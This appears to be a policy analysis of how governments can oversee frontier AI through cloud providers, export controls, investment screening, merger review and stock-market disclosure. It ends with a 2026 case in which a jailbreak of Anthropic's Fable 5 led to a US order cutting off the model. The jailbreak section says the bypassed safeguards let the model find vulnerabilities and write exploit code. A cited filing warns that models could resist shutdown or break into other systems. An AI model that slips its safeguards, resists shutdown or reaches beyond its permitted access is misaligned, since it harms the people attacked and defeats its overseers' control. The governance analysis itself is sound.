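American lawmakers have since focused on Chinese companies that rent advanced chips abroad. Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli* summarises one such case, first reported by *The Wall Street Journal*. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, gained access to about 2,300 restricted Nvidia chips in Indonesia under a contract reportedly worth $100 million. The Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer.

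The Commerce Department did not treat cloud services as exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* concluded that without that rule, no American export control would restrict renting out computing power.

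The Remote Access Security Act would give the department clear authority over such rentals. The House of Representatives passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, a few weeks after two senators introduced their own version. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the American think tank IAPS, argues that the Senate text defines cloud services too narrowly. The Senate had still not passed the bill by early December, when several lawmakers wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

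In November the Commerce Department acted on its own, but reports disagree about what it did. ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* describes a rule of 16 November that tightened controls on remote access to advanced chips. The Standard says the department announced the next day that it would restrict chip shipments to countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Both may be describing the same measure. The department already controls chip exports, so it could restrict sales to a data centre based on the centre's customers without waiting for Congress.

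Nvidia has told customers that it will not sell to companies that rent more than half of their AI chips to Chinese firms, according to ABP Live. It will also require some foreign cloud companies to use technology that tracks where the chips are.

These measures all concern who uses the chips, and none requires a developer to test a model or secure it better. But a provider that has to identify its customers and measure their use could use the same records to apply a safety condition. For instance, it could refuse to start a large training run until the developer showed that it had notified a regulator. The provider would still have to rely on someone else to judge whether the model was safe.

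### Which state can give the orders

A cloud provider can serve as an intermediary only for a government it must obey. In a 2025 paper on compute sovereignty, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu distinguish three kinds of control over AI computing, based on where the data centre is, the nationality of the company that provides the computing, and the nationality of the company that designed the chips.

The state where a data centre stands can send in inspectors or cut the power. The cloud provider's home state can demand records and have accounts suspended. The chip designer's home state can restrict new supplies, though it has little direct power over chips that already work. If Mistral rents Nvidia chips in a French data centre from an American company, the French government has power over the site, and the US government has power over the provider and the supply of new chips. Moving to a French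 provider would leave the United States with power only over new chip supplies.

Richardson and colleagues' study of 775 data-centre projects, worth $360 billion in total, gives the best available picture of who runs data centres outside the United States. The researchers asked an AI search tool the same question about each of 193 countries, then ran ordinary searches where it found nothing clear. They recorded 26 facts about each project, reviewed them by hand, and used investment size as a rough measure of computing power.

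| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese, including projects in China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

The figures are rounded, so some columns do not add up to 100%. American companies' projects are much larger on average than the others. The American share of investment rises to about 75% if projects with no known operator are left out. Twenty-six countries had American operators but no Chinese ones, eight had Chinese operators but no American ones, and only five had both: Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia.

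The method may exaggerate American influence. The search question was about "partnerships with large companies", which could favour projects with famous foreign partners, and Chinese projects are harder to find in public reports. The study also counts a company as an operator if it runs the site or provides cloud services. Its list of American operators includes Equinix, which mostly rents out space and power for other companies' machines. Such a landlord can shut a tenant out of the site, but it usually cannot see how much computation the tenant uses or suspend one of the tenant's customers.

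Chip design is even more concentrated. Every AI project in the study that disclosed its chips used American designs. A country that builds its own data centre and hires a local operator will therefore probably still need American permission to expand it.

### An American data centre in Norland

Suppose Osprey, the hypothetical developer from the previous section, is American. It rents 5,000 chips from Halyard, an American cloud company with a data centre in Norland, and uses them to answer requests from Norland and its neighbours. Norland's government can give Halyard several kinds of order.

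- Before construction, planners can refuse permission or attach conditions, such as a duty to report large customers. Once the building is finished, this power matters mainly when Halyard wants to expand.
- The grid operator can limit the power supply. This affects all of Halyard's customers, including hospitals and banks that have nothing to do with Osprey.
- Inspectors can enter the site, count the chips and demand records. They may find a copy of Osprey's model on the servers, but it will probably be encrypted, and the keys may be abroad.
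- A court or regulator can order Halyard to stop serving Osprey from the site, or shut down the site altogether.

Host states do use their planning and electricity rules. Richardson and colleagues found reports of serious setbacks at 12% of the projects they studied. The most common causes were politics or regulation in the host country, and shortages of money, energy, staff or chips. In the Netherlands the share was 25%, and environmental rules were a persistent cause.

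The US government can work through Halyard's head office. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American investigators can use a warrant or other legal order to obtain data that an American provider controls, even if it is stored abroad. Congress settled this question for American providers while the Supreme Court was considering it in *United States v. Microsoft*. The act concerns evidence for criminal investigations, so it does not allow the government to inspect Osprey's model routinely. To suspend a customer, the government would need another law, such as one on sanctions.

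The two governments' orders may conflict. Suppose American investigators demand records of what Norlanders typed into Osprey's model, and Norland's privacy law forbids Halyard to send them. The CLOUD Act lets a provider ask a US court to cancel such an order, but only if the customer is not American and the foreign country has a data agreement with the United States. Halyard cannot use this provision because its customer, Osprey, is American. A US court may still consider Norland's law under older legal principles. If it upholds the order, Halyard has to break one country's law or the other's.

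A dispute over whether the service should continue would end differently, because either government could stop it more easily than the other could keep it running. Suppose the United States orders Halyard to cut off Norland's health ministry, and Norland orders it to continue serving the ministry. Halyard's engineers can close the ministry's account from America. Norland can fine the company and seize the building, but it would struggle to keep the service running without Halyard's software, passwords and updates. If instead Norland orders the site to close, the United States cannot keep it open from abroad.

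Either state can therefore stop the service, but neither can easily keep it running alone. American ownership does little to prevent Norland from shutting down a dangerous model in its territory. Foreign ownership is a much bigger problem for a government that depends on the service continuing.

### Microsoft and the International Criminal Court

European politicians often cite the International Criminal Court, in The Hague, as proof that the United States can switch off a foreign institution's cloud services. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions over the court's investigations of Americans and Israelis, and the US government imposed them on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

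Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, but acknowledged that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection. Both versions can be true, since Khan lost his Microsoft account because of the sanctions while the court as a whole kept its services. It is less clear who made the final decision, because Microsoft said it had consulted the court but has not explained publicly who disconnected him.

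The claim that Microsoft cut off the court is therefore wrong, but the worry behind it is reasonable. The sanctions targeted a person, yet they affected a service that an international body used in the Netherlands. A European Union law forbids European companies to obey certain American sanctions, but the EU had not extended that law to these.

Later events suggest that a provider has some choice. When the United States sanctioned four of the court's judges in June 2025, their email accounts stayed open, according to *The New York Times*. Microsoft told the newspaper that it had changed its policies to protect customers in such situations. The court was apparently not reassured, because in October it confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

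The case concerned email, which the court could replace within months. An AI developer that lost tens of thousands of chips would find it much harder to replace them while computing power is scarce.

### When the work moves elsewhere

A developer can respond to an order in one country by moving its work to another. This is easiest with inference, the running of a finished model, because a copy of the model fits on a small number of servers and each user's request can go to a different site. If Norland stops Halyard from serving Osprey, Osprey can answer the same requests from a data centre 1,500 kilometres away. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the round trip adds about 15 milliseconds to an answer that may take several seconds. To stop the service at home, Norland would also have to block the connection or the payments.

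A training run is harder to move than a finished model because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly. A developer can save its progress and continue elsewhere, but only if it can find another large cluster. A state that hosts a training run therefore has more leverage over the developer than one that only hosts a finished model. Few states are in that position, since most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States.

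Training runs are becoming somewhat easier to split across sites. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that large runs needed chips in one place, but Google had already trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres. A provider can easily detect a run split across its own sites. A run split across several providers would be harder to detect, because they would have to share information about their customers. Egan and Heim warn that American competition law may restrict such sharing.

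Strict rules in one country could also drive customers to providers in another. Heim and colleagues suggest that the United States and its allies could sell advanced chips only to countries that adopt the same oversight. They acknowledge that this could harm American chipmakers and would work only while the United States and its allies lead in chips. This arrangement would also leave Norland dependent on rules written by the larger countries.

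A cloud provider is much less useful to regulators as an intermediary when it is also the developer. Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, so no independent provider can report on them or cut off their computing power. Heim and colleagues think regulators may need to inspect such companies directly or set up schemes for employees to report violations. They see a similar danger in close partnerships, such as Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic, where the provider has a financial interest in the developer's success.

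Even a fully independent provider may hesitate to suspend a customer that rents a large part of its capacity. A regulator can overcome that reluctance with penalties if it can enforce them against the provider. Britain could order a cloud company to report on a developer that rents a data centre in London. But to learn how Google DeepMind uses computing power abroad, it would have to ask Google, which is both the provider and the parent company.

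## Ownership, investment and merger review

Google is responsible for DeepMind's computing because it bought the laboratory in January 2014. At the time, Britain had no law requiring foreign buyers of AI companies to seek permission. It has one now, as do the United States, China and most EU countries. Under these investment screening laws, a government reviews foreign purchases of domestic companies for risks to national security. The buyer needs the government's consent and may make substantial commitments to get it.

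### How a review works

An American cloud company that wanted to buy 30% of Mistral would need the French government's approval, because France requires it when an investor from outside the EU passes 25% of the votes in a company that works on sensitive technology, including AI. The buyer would have to notify the economy ministry and wait while officials found out who is financing the purchase and what the stake would let the buyer see or decide. The minister can approve the purchase, forbid it, or attach conditions, such as keeping certain research in France.

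After the deal closes, the minister can enforce those conditions but cannot easily add new ones. If the buyer closed without approval, the minister can order it to reverse the deal, but by then the buyer may have read the code and moved the engineers.

| Regime | What triggers a review | Threshold | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) | Foreign control of an American business, or a smaller stake in a sensitive one that brings a board seat, technical information or a say in decisions | No minimum size | Set conditions; the president can block or undo a deal, sometimes years later if nobody notified it |
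| Britain: National Security and Investment Act 2021 | A change of control over a company or an asset such as source code, even if the buyer is British | Compulsory notification above 25% of shares or votes in listed fields, including AI; ministers can also call in deals that bring only "material influence" | Set conditions, block or unwind, normally within five years of the deal and six months of learning about it |
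| EU: 2019 regulation and national laws | Foreign investment that may affect security or public order | Each member state sets its own | Member states decide; the Commission can only give an opinion |
| China: 2021 security review measures | Foreign investment in military fields, or foreign control of a business in others, such as key technology | No minimum size; control can mean half the shares, or real influence with fewer | Set conditions, block, or order a sale that restores the earlier position; no appeal to the courts |

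The EU agreed in December 2025 to require every member state to screen foreign investment in certain fields, including AI, but national governments will still make the decisions.

All four regimes exist to protect security or public order. A minister who wanted a buyer to accept safety tests would have to link the tests to a security or public order risk, which is easier for a model that can break into computer networks than for one that gives bad medical advice. The state can also act only when somebody wants to buy a local company or asset. OpenAI can sell to Australians for years without triggering a review, because selling a service is not an investment.

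Unwinding a deal can take years. Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, took over a chip factory in Wales in July 2021. Britain ordered it to sell most of the factory in November 2022, and the sale closed in March 2024. In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to give up TikTok's American business, which had grown partly out of an app that ByteDance bought in 2017. ByteDance kept control until January 2026, and Congress had to pass a separate law to end it.

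### DeepMind, bought before the rules

If Google tried to buy DeepMind today, it would need British approval, and ministers could ask it to keep important research in London or protect the models better. But the 2021 Act covers only deals completed since 12 November 2020, so ministers cannot reopen the original purchase.

DeepMind's founders obtained their own promise from Google, which agreed as part of the sale to set up an ethics board. DeepMind's managers later spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure. Google ended those talks in 2021, according to *The Wall Street Journal*, and merged DeepMind with its Brain laboratory in 2023. The British government was not a party to the promise and could not enforce it.

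Several British laws still apply to the part of DeepMind that is in London.

- Under company law, DeepMind's British companies have to file accounts and name their directors and controllers. Ministers can demand documents if they suspect misconduct.
- Employment law protects workers who report crimes or dangers to health and safety, whatever their contracts say. A researcher could therefore give officials information that Google had not volunteered.
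- Export law requires a licence to send certain military and dual-use technology abroad, even by computer. It could stop a transfer from London to California, but only of technology on the control lists, which leave out most AI models.
- The 2021 Act covers future deals. If Google sold DeepMind, or licensed a sensitive program to another company, ministers could review it. The first deal they blocked, in 2022, was a licence for camera technology from the University of Manchester to a Chinese company.

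None of these laws lets Britain choose DeepMind's directors, keep the laboratory in London or obtain a model that Google stores in the United States. No British law requires Google to submit a new model for testing before release either, so the government can do this testing only if Google agrees. Britain's best protection is probably that Google would lose researchers if it moved the laboratory.

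### Manus, undone after the company had left

China has undone the purchase of an AI company that had already moved abroad. Butterfly Effect, a start-up with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, made Manus, an AI agent that browses the internet and writes reports for its users. In the summer of 2025 it turned Manus into a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought Manus that December for more than $2 billion.

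Chinese officials began an investigation almost immediately. In March 2026 they barred two of the three co-founders from leaving the country, according to Barchart's *Meta Is Unwinding Its $2 Billion Deal With Manus*. In April the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency that runs China's security reviews, ordered Meta to reverse the deal.

Meta maintained that its purchase of Manus "complied fully with applicable law" (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026), but it obeyed China's order to reverse the deal. By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems, and Manus's founders were looking for $1 billion to help buy the company back (Stan, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, 2026).

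On 11 August Manus announced that it was becoming independent again. It told some users that it would delete the data they had generated since 29 December, when Meta took over, and gave them until 23 August to save copies. *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, describes the separation from Meta as a rare unwinding of a large cross-border technology deal.

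China therefore got the result it had ordered. The terms of the separation, including who now owns Manus and what they paid, do not appear to be public. It is also unclear whether Meta recovered any of the money it had already paid to early investors such as Tencent.

The exit ban worked because two of the founders were in China, wherever their company was registered. Meta also risked losing revenue from Chinese advertisers, which came to about $18 billion in 2024. If all the founders had stayed in Singapore and Meta had earned nothing in China, the order might have been as hard to enforce as the French fine on Clearview.

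A state can keep control over a company that has moved abroad if it still has power over the founders or the buyer. Britain would find this method hard to copy, because ministers cannot impose travel bans on executives merely to put pressure on a commercial deal.

The order could require the shares to be returned and files deleted, but it could not make Meta's engineers forget what they had learned in the meantime. Manus built its agent largely on other companies' models, so the case doesn't show whether a state could recover a frontier model after its developer had copied it abroad.

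### Three British inquiries that went no further

Competition authorities also review changes of ownership, but their purpose is to protect rivals and customers. Between 2023 and 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined three partnerships between cloud companies and American AI developers. In each case it had to decide whether the investor had gained enough control for the partnership to count legally as a merger.

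The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) sets out when the authority can review a merger. Two businesses must have come under common ownership or control, and either the target's British turnover or the parties' combined share of a British market must be large enough. If the deal is already complete, the authority has four months from the deal, or from when the important facts become known, to refer it for a full investigation.

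Control has three levels. An investor has material influence if it can affect a company's commercial policy, de facto control if it can determine that policy, and legal control if it has a controlling interest. Moving from a lower level to a higher one counts as a new merger.

Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI but had no right to appoint a director. It also supplied OpenAI's computing and held an exclusive licence to most of its intellectual property. Microsoft conceded that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. The concession carried little risk for Microsoft, because the time limit for reviewing how it gained that influence had long passed. The authority had not investigated in 2019, when OpenAI was not selling anything in Britain.

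The CMA still had to decide whether Microsoft's influence had since grown into de facto control. It became suspicious in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and reinstated him within days. Microsoft had briefly hired Altman and offered jobs to OpenAI's staff. But it had received less than an hour's notice of the dismissal, and most of OpenAI's employees had also threatened to resign. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had influenced these events without driving them.

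The computing contract was stronger evidence of control. Microsoft's hold over OpenAI's supply of computing let it put significant pressure on the company, and had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models. In January 2025, while the inquiry was still open, the companies loosened Microsoft's exclusive rights. OpenAI had also found other investors and made deals that did not suit Microsoft. In March the authority decided that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" but not control, and that it therefore had no power to investigate further.

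The CMA ended its review of Amazon's partnership with Anthropic without deciding whether Amazon had material influence over the company, because Anthropic's British turnover was no more than £70 million and the two companies did not have a 25% share of any British market (Competition Intelligence, 2024). Amazon had the right to be consulted on significant business issues and to be told of any possible change of control in time to make a counteroffer, according to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* on the partnership. The CMA thought such rights could contribute to material influence.

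Google had similar consultation rights, supplied computing to Anthropic and held notes that could convert into non-voting shares. In this case the authority did assess influence, and found that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic. Anthropic's turnover was again too low to meet the threshold, Silicon Republic reports.

Some of Google's rights were in a private side letter first signed in October 2022. The CMA learned of those rights only in April 2024, during its inquiry into Amazon, according to its *Summary of phase 1 decision* on Google. A regulator that screens deals by their published terms could easily miss such rights.

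Turnover would be less of an obstacle now. Anthropic had revenue of $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). If only 1% of that came from Britain, it would be about $330 million, well above the present threshold of £100 million. But to open a merger inquiry, the authority would still need a recent increase in someone's control of the company and a concern about competition, so it could not open one solely because a model was unsafe.

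### Influence without votes

An investor can stay below the usual thresholds by buying non-voting shares, which give it part of the profits but no say in electing directors, or notes that convert into shares later. It can also pay partly in cloud credits, which the developer can spend only on the investor's computers. Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported in January 2025 that such partnerships had required developers to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud.

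Suppose Halyard, the fictional cloud company, invests $3 billion in Osprey, two-thirds of it in credits, and receives 8% of the company in non-voting shares. Osprey adapts its software to Halyard's machines and soon does 60% of its computing on them. Halyard then hints that its next data centre may go to another customer.

If Osprey needed a year to find equal capacity and lost a quarter of its sales in that time, the delay would cost it $4 billion of its $16 billion annual margin, which is more than Halyard's entire investment. Osprey's managers would therefore have to take Halyard's wishes seriously, even though Halyard has no votes and is far below a 25% threshold.

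The British material influence test can take such dependence into account. CFIUS can also consider more than ownership percentages, but it reviews only foreign investors, so it would have no role if Halyard and Osprey are both American.

Amazon was due to own 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7% after Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026, generally without voting rights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The final offering was larger than planned, so the stakes may differ slightly. Amazon would own 23.8% if it converted all its notes, but it chose to keep an ownership cap that prevents this, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*.

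A company owned by Anthropic's seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust elects a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

Amazon still has influence as a supplier. Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years, and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI business by 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. But The Tech Portal puts all of Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments at about $895 billion, so Amazon's minimum is about an eighth of the total. Amazon would also damage its own stake, worth more than $100 billion, if it cut Anthropic off. Because Anthropic depends on several suppliers that are also investors, each may have less power over it than Microsoft had over OpenAI in 2023.

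### Foreign money and the states behind it

The table gives the main documented stakes. Those in OpenAI are older and less certain, because it has raised more money since.

| Investor | Company | Stake | Known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, United States | Anthropic | 14.7% after the listing | Generally no votes |
| Google, United States | Anthropic | 13.7% after the listing | Generally no votes |
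| GIC, Singapore's sovereign fund | Anthropic | Over $4.5 billion invested; percentage not public | Not public |
| Microsoft, United States | OpenAI | About 27% in October 2025 | Major cloud supplier |
| SoftBank, Japan | OpenAI | About 11% at the end of 2025; it has since agreed to invest more | Not public in full |
| MGX, Abu Dhabi | OpenAI | Not public | Not public |
| Microsoft, United States | G42 | $1.5 billion invested; percentage not public | Board seat and a security agreement |
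| ASML, Netherlands | Mistral | About 11% in September 2025 | Seat on an advisory committee |

The CMA notes that SoftBank and MGX also helped to fund Stargate, which planned to start by investing $100 billion in American data centres for OpenAI. Their money matters most when the developer expects to need more of it. In a memo to staff that *Wired* published in 2025, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said that Gulf investors could gain some soft power from the hope that they would invest again. An investor without votes can use that hope to ask for a data centre or early access to a product.

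The investor's government does not always share this influence. Abu Dhabi and Singapore own or control their funds and can decide what the funds ask for. Japan can regulate SoftBank but does not run it, and would struggle to make it demand a safety test from OpenAI.

American investment screening limits what a foreign state-owned fund can ask for in return for its money. If Norland's sovereign fund offered Osprey $5 billion for a small stake, on condition that Norland's testers could inspect the company's models, CFIUS could review the deal. It can review a foreign stake of any size in a sensitive technology business if the stake gives the investor access to important non-public technical information. Norland could probably avoid a review by giving up the inspections, but it would then lose the access it was investing to get.

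Microsoft's investment in G42, the Abu Dhabi company, worked in the opposite direction. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to run its services on Microsoft's cloud. The companies also signed an assurance agreement on security and the responsible use of AI, worked out with the American and Emirati governments. The agreement's full text does not appear to be public.

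Microsoft told Reuters that it could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London. Courts in most countries will enforce an arbitration award, but they often refuse to collect a foreign regulator's fine. Microsoft could therefore collect from G42's assets in places where an American official could not. But Microsoft decides whether to bring the claim, and its interests may not match those of the US government. G42 also needed American export licences for chips, so it is hard to know how much of its cooperation was due to the investment.

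### What a stock-market listing reveals

The state where a company raises capital can also regulate what it tells investors. Anthropic sold its shares in New York, so it had to register them with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and publish a long account of its business. The SEC can punish false or misleading statements, but it does not judge whether the company's product is safe. Anthropic's *Form S-1* includes the usual notice that the SEC has neither approved nor disapproved the shares.

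Anthropic's IPO filing disclosed Amazon's percentage stake in the company, the founders' voting power and the computing contracts. In June 2026 Amazon had still not disclosed its stake, which outsiders put in the mid-to-high teens, Fortune (2026) reported. The filing also included 93 pages of risks. Anthropic warned that its models could resist being shut down or gain access to other organisations' systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also warned that it might be unable to insure against the damage from a catastrophic accident, International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports.

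Any foreign regulator can read these documents, and they are more dependable than a blog post because investors can sue over serious errors in them. But they leave out most shareholders. Anthropic named only Amazon and Google as significant holders, since it did not have to identify most investors with less than 5%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. At the offer price, a 5% stake would be worth about $55 billion, so a foreign government could hold a very large stake without appearing in the filing.

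Securities law is also based on what matters to investors, which may differ from what matters to a foreign public. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Norland's fine of 40 million euros would be less than 0.5% of that, so investors might reasonably ignore it.

A 2023 SEC rule requires listed companies to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The rule concerns harm to the company's own systems and data, so it would not clearly cover an agent that broke into somebody else's. It would probably not require a company to report a breach like the one at Medicare.

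Anthropic listed in its home country, the United States, so the listing gave the US more authority over a company it could already regulate. Australia or Norland would gain similar authority only if Anthropic also raised money on their exchanges, and few frontier developers need a small country's stock market.

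## What the home state can do: cutting off models and retaliating

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreigners access to its two newest models. Within five hours, Anthropic had withdrawn the models from every customer worldwide, and no host state had a say in the decision.

The US government can also protect its developers from foreign regulators by threatening tariffs or visa bans. A country such as Australia or France therefore risks both losing access to US models it wants to use and facing retaliation for restricting others.

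### From a jailbreak to a worldwide shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of a model that is exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to vetted organisations that used it to find and repair weaknesses through a programme called Project Glasswing.

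American security officials were already uneasy about who had access. In *The week that changed AI*, Herrera and Nolan (2026) report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, to use an earlier version of Mythos. They cite a *Washington Post* report that Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. According to the same report, the National Security Agency was pressing for export controls before Fable came out.

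Then researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic confirmed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order came after the government learned of Amazon's findings. How the government learned of them is less certain. Two unnamed sources told Herrera and Nolan that Amazon's head, Andy Jassy, described the jailbreak to the Treasury secretary by phone on 11 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials.

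Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reports. Both accounts can be true, since a warning from Amazon could have prompted the evaluation. But unless the government had started earlier, it had only about a day between Jassy's call and the order to evaluate the risks.

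The two sides also disagree about what happened on 12 June. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused, according to Fortune (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

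### How an export law reached a hosted model

The order relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require a licence before certain goods, software or technology leave the country. The department usually does this by publishing a rule. It can also send a company an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on that company immediately and without public consultation.

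The department has fairly regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letter to Anthropic was far broader, because it required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could use the two models. Kessler said the letter did not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licences.

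The letter covered foreigners in the United States through a rule on deemed exports. If Osprey shows controlled technology to an engineer from Norland who works in its Seattle office on a temporary visa, the law treats this as an export to Norland. A colleague with permanent residence does not count as foreign. Anthropic therefore had to shut out some of its own staff as well as foreign customers. It had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, so it also disabled the models for Americans whom the order allowed to use them.

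Lawyers doubt that using a model counts as an export. A customer sends a question and gets an answer, but the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, stay on Anthropic's servers. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that using software remotely, without receiving the technology behind it, was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The House's vote for the Remote Access Security Act also suggests that many lawmakers thought the department lacked authority over remote access.

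The government could reply that a foreign company may copy some of a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to working out a program's source code from the version that runs on a customer's computer. Working out the source code is also possible, though laborious, yet the deemed-export rule exempts the version the customer runs.

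*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) offers the government a better argument: some of the model's answers, such as working instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology. But the letter restricted both models entirely and did not identify any dangerous answers. It also cited a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, which is a strange basis for shutting out a Canadian law firm.

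The critics seem to have the stronger argument, though no court had ruled on it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never decide the question. Anthropic complied within hours because the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and the company could not move out of the government's reach. Britain, by contrast, spent more than four years arguing with Clearview about whether British law applied to the company.

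### Release to partners and the limits on GPT-5.6

On 26 June the Commerce Department sent a second letter, which let certain trusted American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. It also restored access for those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable 5 remained restricted until 30 June, when the department lifted the restrictions on both models. Customers around the world could use Fable 5 again the next day, but Anthropic still had to work with the government on restoring Mythos 5 to its foreign partners.

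According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the department cited Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for releasing these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

The company also offered to give government testers earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with them, and set aside computing power for their research. Some of this continued nearly two years of cooperation, so not all of it resulted from the order.

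OpenAI accepted limits on its own new models without receiving a letter. On 26 June it announced three GPT-5.6 models but made them available only to a group of organisations whose names it had shared with the government. The group had around 20 members, all approved by the government, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it did this at the government's request, but did not want such a process to become "the long-term default" because it kept useful tools from customers and "global partners".

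Commerce Department specialists then carried out more tests while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. The public release followed on 9 July. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a source said the government had given OpenAI a "green light", but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". An executive order of 2 June had ruled out compulsory federal licensing of AI models and set up a voluntary scheme for developers to share a model with the government for up to 30 days before release.

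OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. In July Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignore the voluntary scheme. A request backed by that threat can delay a release as effectively as a licensing requirement, but it gives the company no formal decision to challenge in court.

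### Whether cutting off access made the model safer

The security case for the order began with Mythos's hacking ability. Fable used the same underlying model, and only its safeguards kept the public from using that ability, so a way around them could matter a great deal. DW reports that officials feared foreign militaries and intelligence services could use such models to find and exploit software weaknesses. Sacks claimed that the jailbreak gave users something that worked as a cyber weapon. Someone familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" by dismissing the problem as isolated.

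Anthropic says the jailbreak led Fable to find some vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. It says less capable models, including a Chinese one, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit code, including the much smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but others could check the results fairly easily. Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask every day.

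The public evidence suggests that this jailbreak added little to what an attacker could already do, and the government does not appear to have published any technical evidence to the contrary. It may have had better reasons that it could not disclose, and its worries about who was using Mythos did not depend on this one jailbreak.

The order did lead Anthropic to change its product. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials had first demanded safeguards that nobody could get around, which many security experts consider impossible, but they settled for much less.

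The shutdown also harmed security by taking both models away from defenders. According to Cybersecurity News (2026), more than 100 researchers objected that the ban was hampering legitimate security work.

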